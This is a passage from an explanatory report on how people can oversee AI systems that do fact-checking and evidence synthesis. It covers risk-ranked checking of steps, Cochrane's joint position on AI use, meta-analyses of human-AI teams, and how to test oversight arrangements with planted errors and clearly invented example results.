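| The search found every trial | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 60 |
| Authors and dates | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

All the checks together would take 74 minutes, but the first three take ten and cover 88% of the total risk. If a wrong answer would waste two hours, the event count is worth checking in the largest trial but not in the smallest. The check in the largest trial takes three minutes and saves an expected 4.3 minutes (0.08 × 0.50 × 0.9 × 120).

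A program can estimate *q* by replacing each answer with the next most plausible one, reapplying the rules and checking whether the conclusion changes. This works well for RoB 2 and for rules that combine sub-claims, because they are explicit.

But suppose a claim is true only if all its parts are, and the system found two parts false. Changing either answer alone leaves the verdict at "false", so a program that changes one answer at a time will report that neither matters. It should also change answers in pairs, and change all answers based on the same source at once. The program can't test a step that isn't on the list, so the overseer should always check separately whether a study, outcome or part of the claim is missing.

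An overseer shouldn't rely only on the AI system to rank the steps by importance, because a system that has misunderstood the question may also rank them wrongly. The overseer could use one of the five checks on a random step. In the example with 20 steps, this lowers the chance of catching a conclusion-changing error from 90% to about 73%, but it gives the overseer some chance of discovering that the ranking is wrong.

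*What level of automation is “good enough”?* similarly suggests setting the level of automation by type of data, with more automation for simple, low-risk items and more human work for complex or risky ones.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence syntheses (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) set out a joint position in Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. Reviewers who use AI have to:

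- take responsibility for the whole review, including the decision to use AI
- show that the AI won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity
- keep the AI under human oversight
- report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is

Under the statement, reviewers should consider who will use the review, how much risk of an error in its conclusions they can tolerate, and how they could reduce that risk. It doesn't specify which steps a person must check. This approach fits well with checking the steps that matter most, and it also allows AI to do the checking. For example, AI could act as a second reviewer when one person screens abstracts alone, which carries an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

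The joint position builds on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair say reviewers should validate tools used for screening, data extraction and quality assessment by testing whether they work well enough in their own review. When AI is used to frame the question, translate searches or draft text, they say a person should verify the output itself.

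People can oversee a tool without confirming every decision it makes. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, give the example of a review for national policymakers under heavy time pressure. In that case, a screening tool that performs well enough could make the decisions itself, provided that it flags disagreements and people can audit everything. They advise reviewers to consider not using a tool if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, or if people can't monitor its output.

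Cochrane acknowledges that there is no consensus on how correct a review should be, even when people do all the work. Its current study of AI tools does set limits, which Gartlehner presents in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. For example, the researchers will stop testing an extraction tool if its sensitivity falls below 90%. In the earlier trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, people working without AI reached 86.5%, so the conventional method would have failed this test. A strict standard for machines is defensible, since one faulty tool can affect hundreds of reviews. But an organisation doesn't make its reviews safer by rejecting a tool that misses 12% of the data and going back to people who miss 13.5%.

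### When a person improves on the machine

Whether adding a person helps depends a good deal on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

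When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same screen for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

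People who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how most fact-checking displays work. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain over whichever of the two did better alone was 0.22, but the 95% interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts.

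*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022–23 alone. A later update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), makes it less likely that the problem was fading, as that result might have suggested. It covered 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 results, out of 1,955, for which researchers had also tested the AI alone.

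In the update, experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI had better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. This is encouraging for oversight by steps, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. Explanations were linked to larger gains over people alone, but that would happen even if they only made people follow the AI more, since the AI is often better than the person at the task.

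*AutoAnalysis* has this problem itself. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Even if all 30 had been right, the error rate could still have been up to 10%, by the rule of thumb for random checks. A second AI agent, from a different model family, checked a further sample, but the researchers note that different models can make the same mistakes.

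The safest inference is that the final decision on each step should go to the person or the system, whichever is better at it. People still have an advantage where they know something the system doesn't, such as what the person asking meant or how large a benefit would have to be to matter to them. Even where the system is more accurate on average, an organisation may need a person to answer for the result or to notice when a usually reliable system starts to fail.

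### Testing an arrangement

To test whether a way of dividing the work helps, a designer can plant errors in fact-checks whose right answers are known. The later steps should follow from the planted error, so that an inconsistency doesn't reveal it. Only some of the errors should change the conclusion, and some should be omissions. The test should also include mistakes the system made itself, because planted ones may be easier to spot. Most of the fact-checks should be right, as in real use, or people will learn to be suspicious of everything.

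A test of the new arrangement needs at least three groups of people, one that sees only the system's verdict, one that sees only the evidence, and one that uses the new arrangement. The evidence-only group matters because quoted evidence was the one display that clearly helped in the Google DeepMind experiment. The designer should also record how well the AI does alone and how well people do without it. Otherwise, the designer could miss that the new arrangement beats showing only the verdict but is still worse than accepting everything the system says.

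Here are invented results for a system that is right on 88 of 100 true-or-false claims:

| Arrangement | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong final answers per 100 | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% | 0% | 12.0 | 0 |
| Verdict only | 30% | 4% | 11.9 | 1 |
| Evidence only | 60% | 5% | 9.2 | 3 |
| Selected steps checked | 70% | 10% | 12.4 | 6 |

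The people who checked selected steps corrected the most errors, but they did slightly worse than the AI alone because they also rejected 8.8 right answers per 100 claims. A test that contained only planted errors would have ranked their method first. The break-even rule can show how inaccurate the AI would have to be for the extra checks to be worthwhile.

A small test can easily miss a real difference between groups. If one group catches 60% of errors and another catches 45%, each group needs to make about 170 judgements of faulty fact-checks for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judges four faulty fact-checks, that requires 43 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

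The designer should measure time from the start of the task until the person has a verified answer, as Cochrane's study of AI tools will. That study will also grade errors by whether they could lead to a wrong conclusion, and will run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results change. The designer should set the thresholds and the rule for choosing steps before the test begins, to avoid the problem that Lai and colleagues found.

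The same people should repeat the test with new claims after a few weeks of practice. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the benefit of quoted evidence disappeared once raters had more experience. A major update to the AI system is another reason to repeat the test, since the new version may make its mistakes in steps that nobody was checking.
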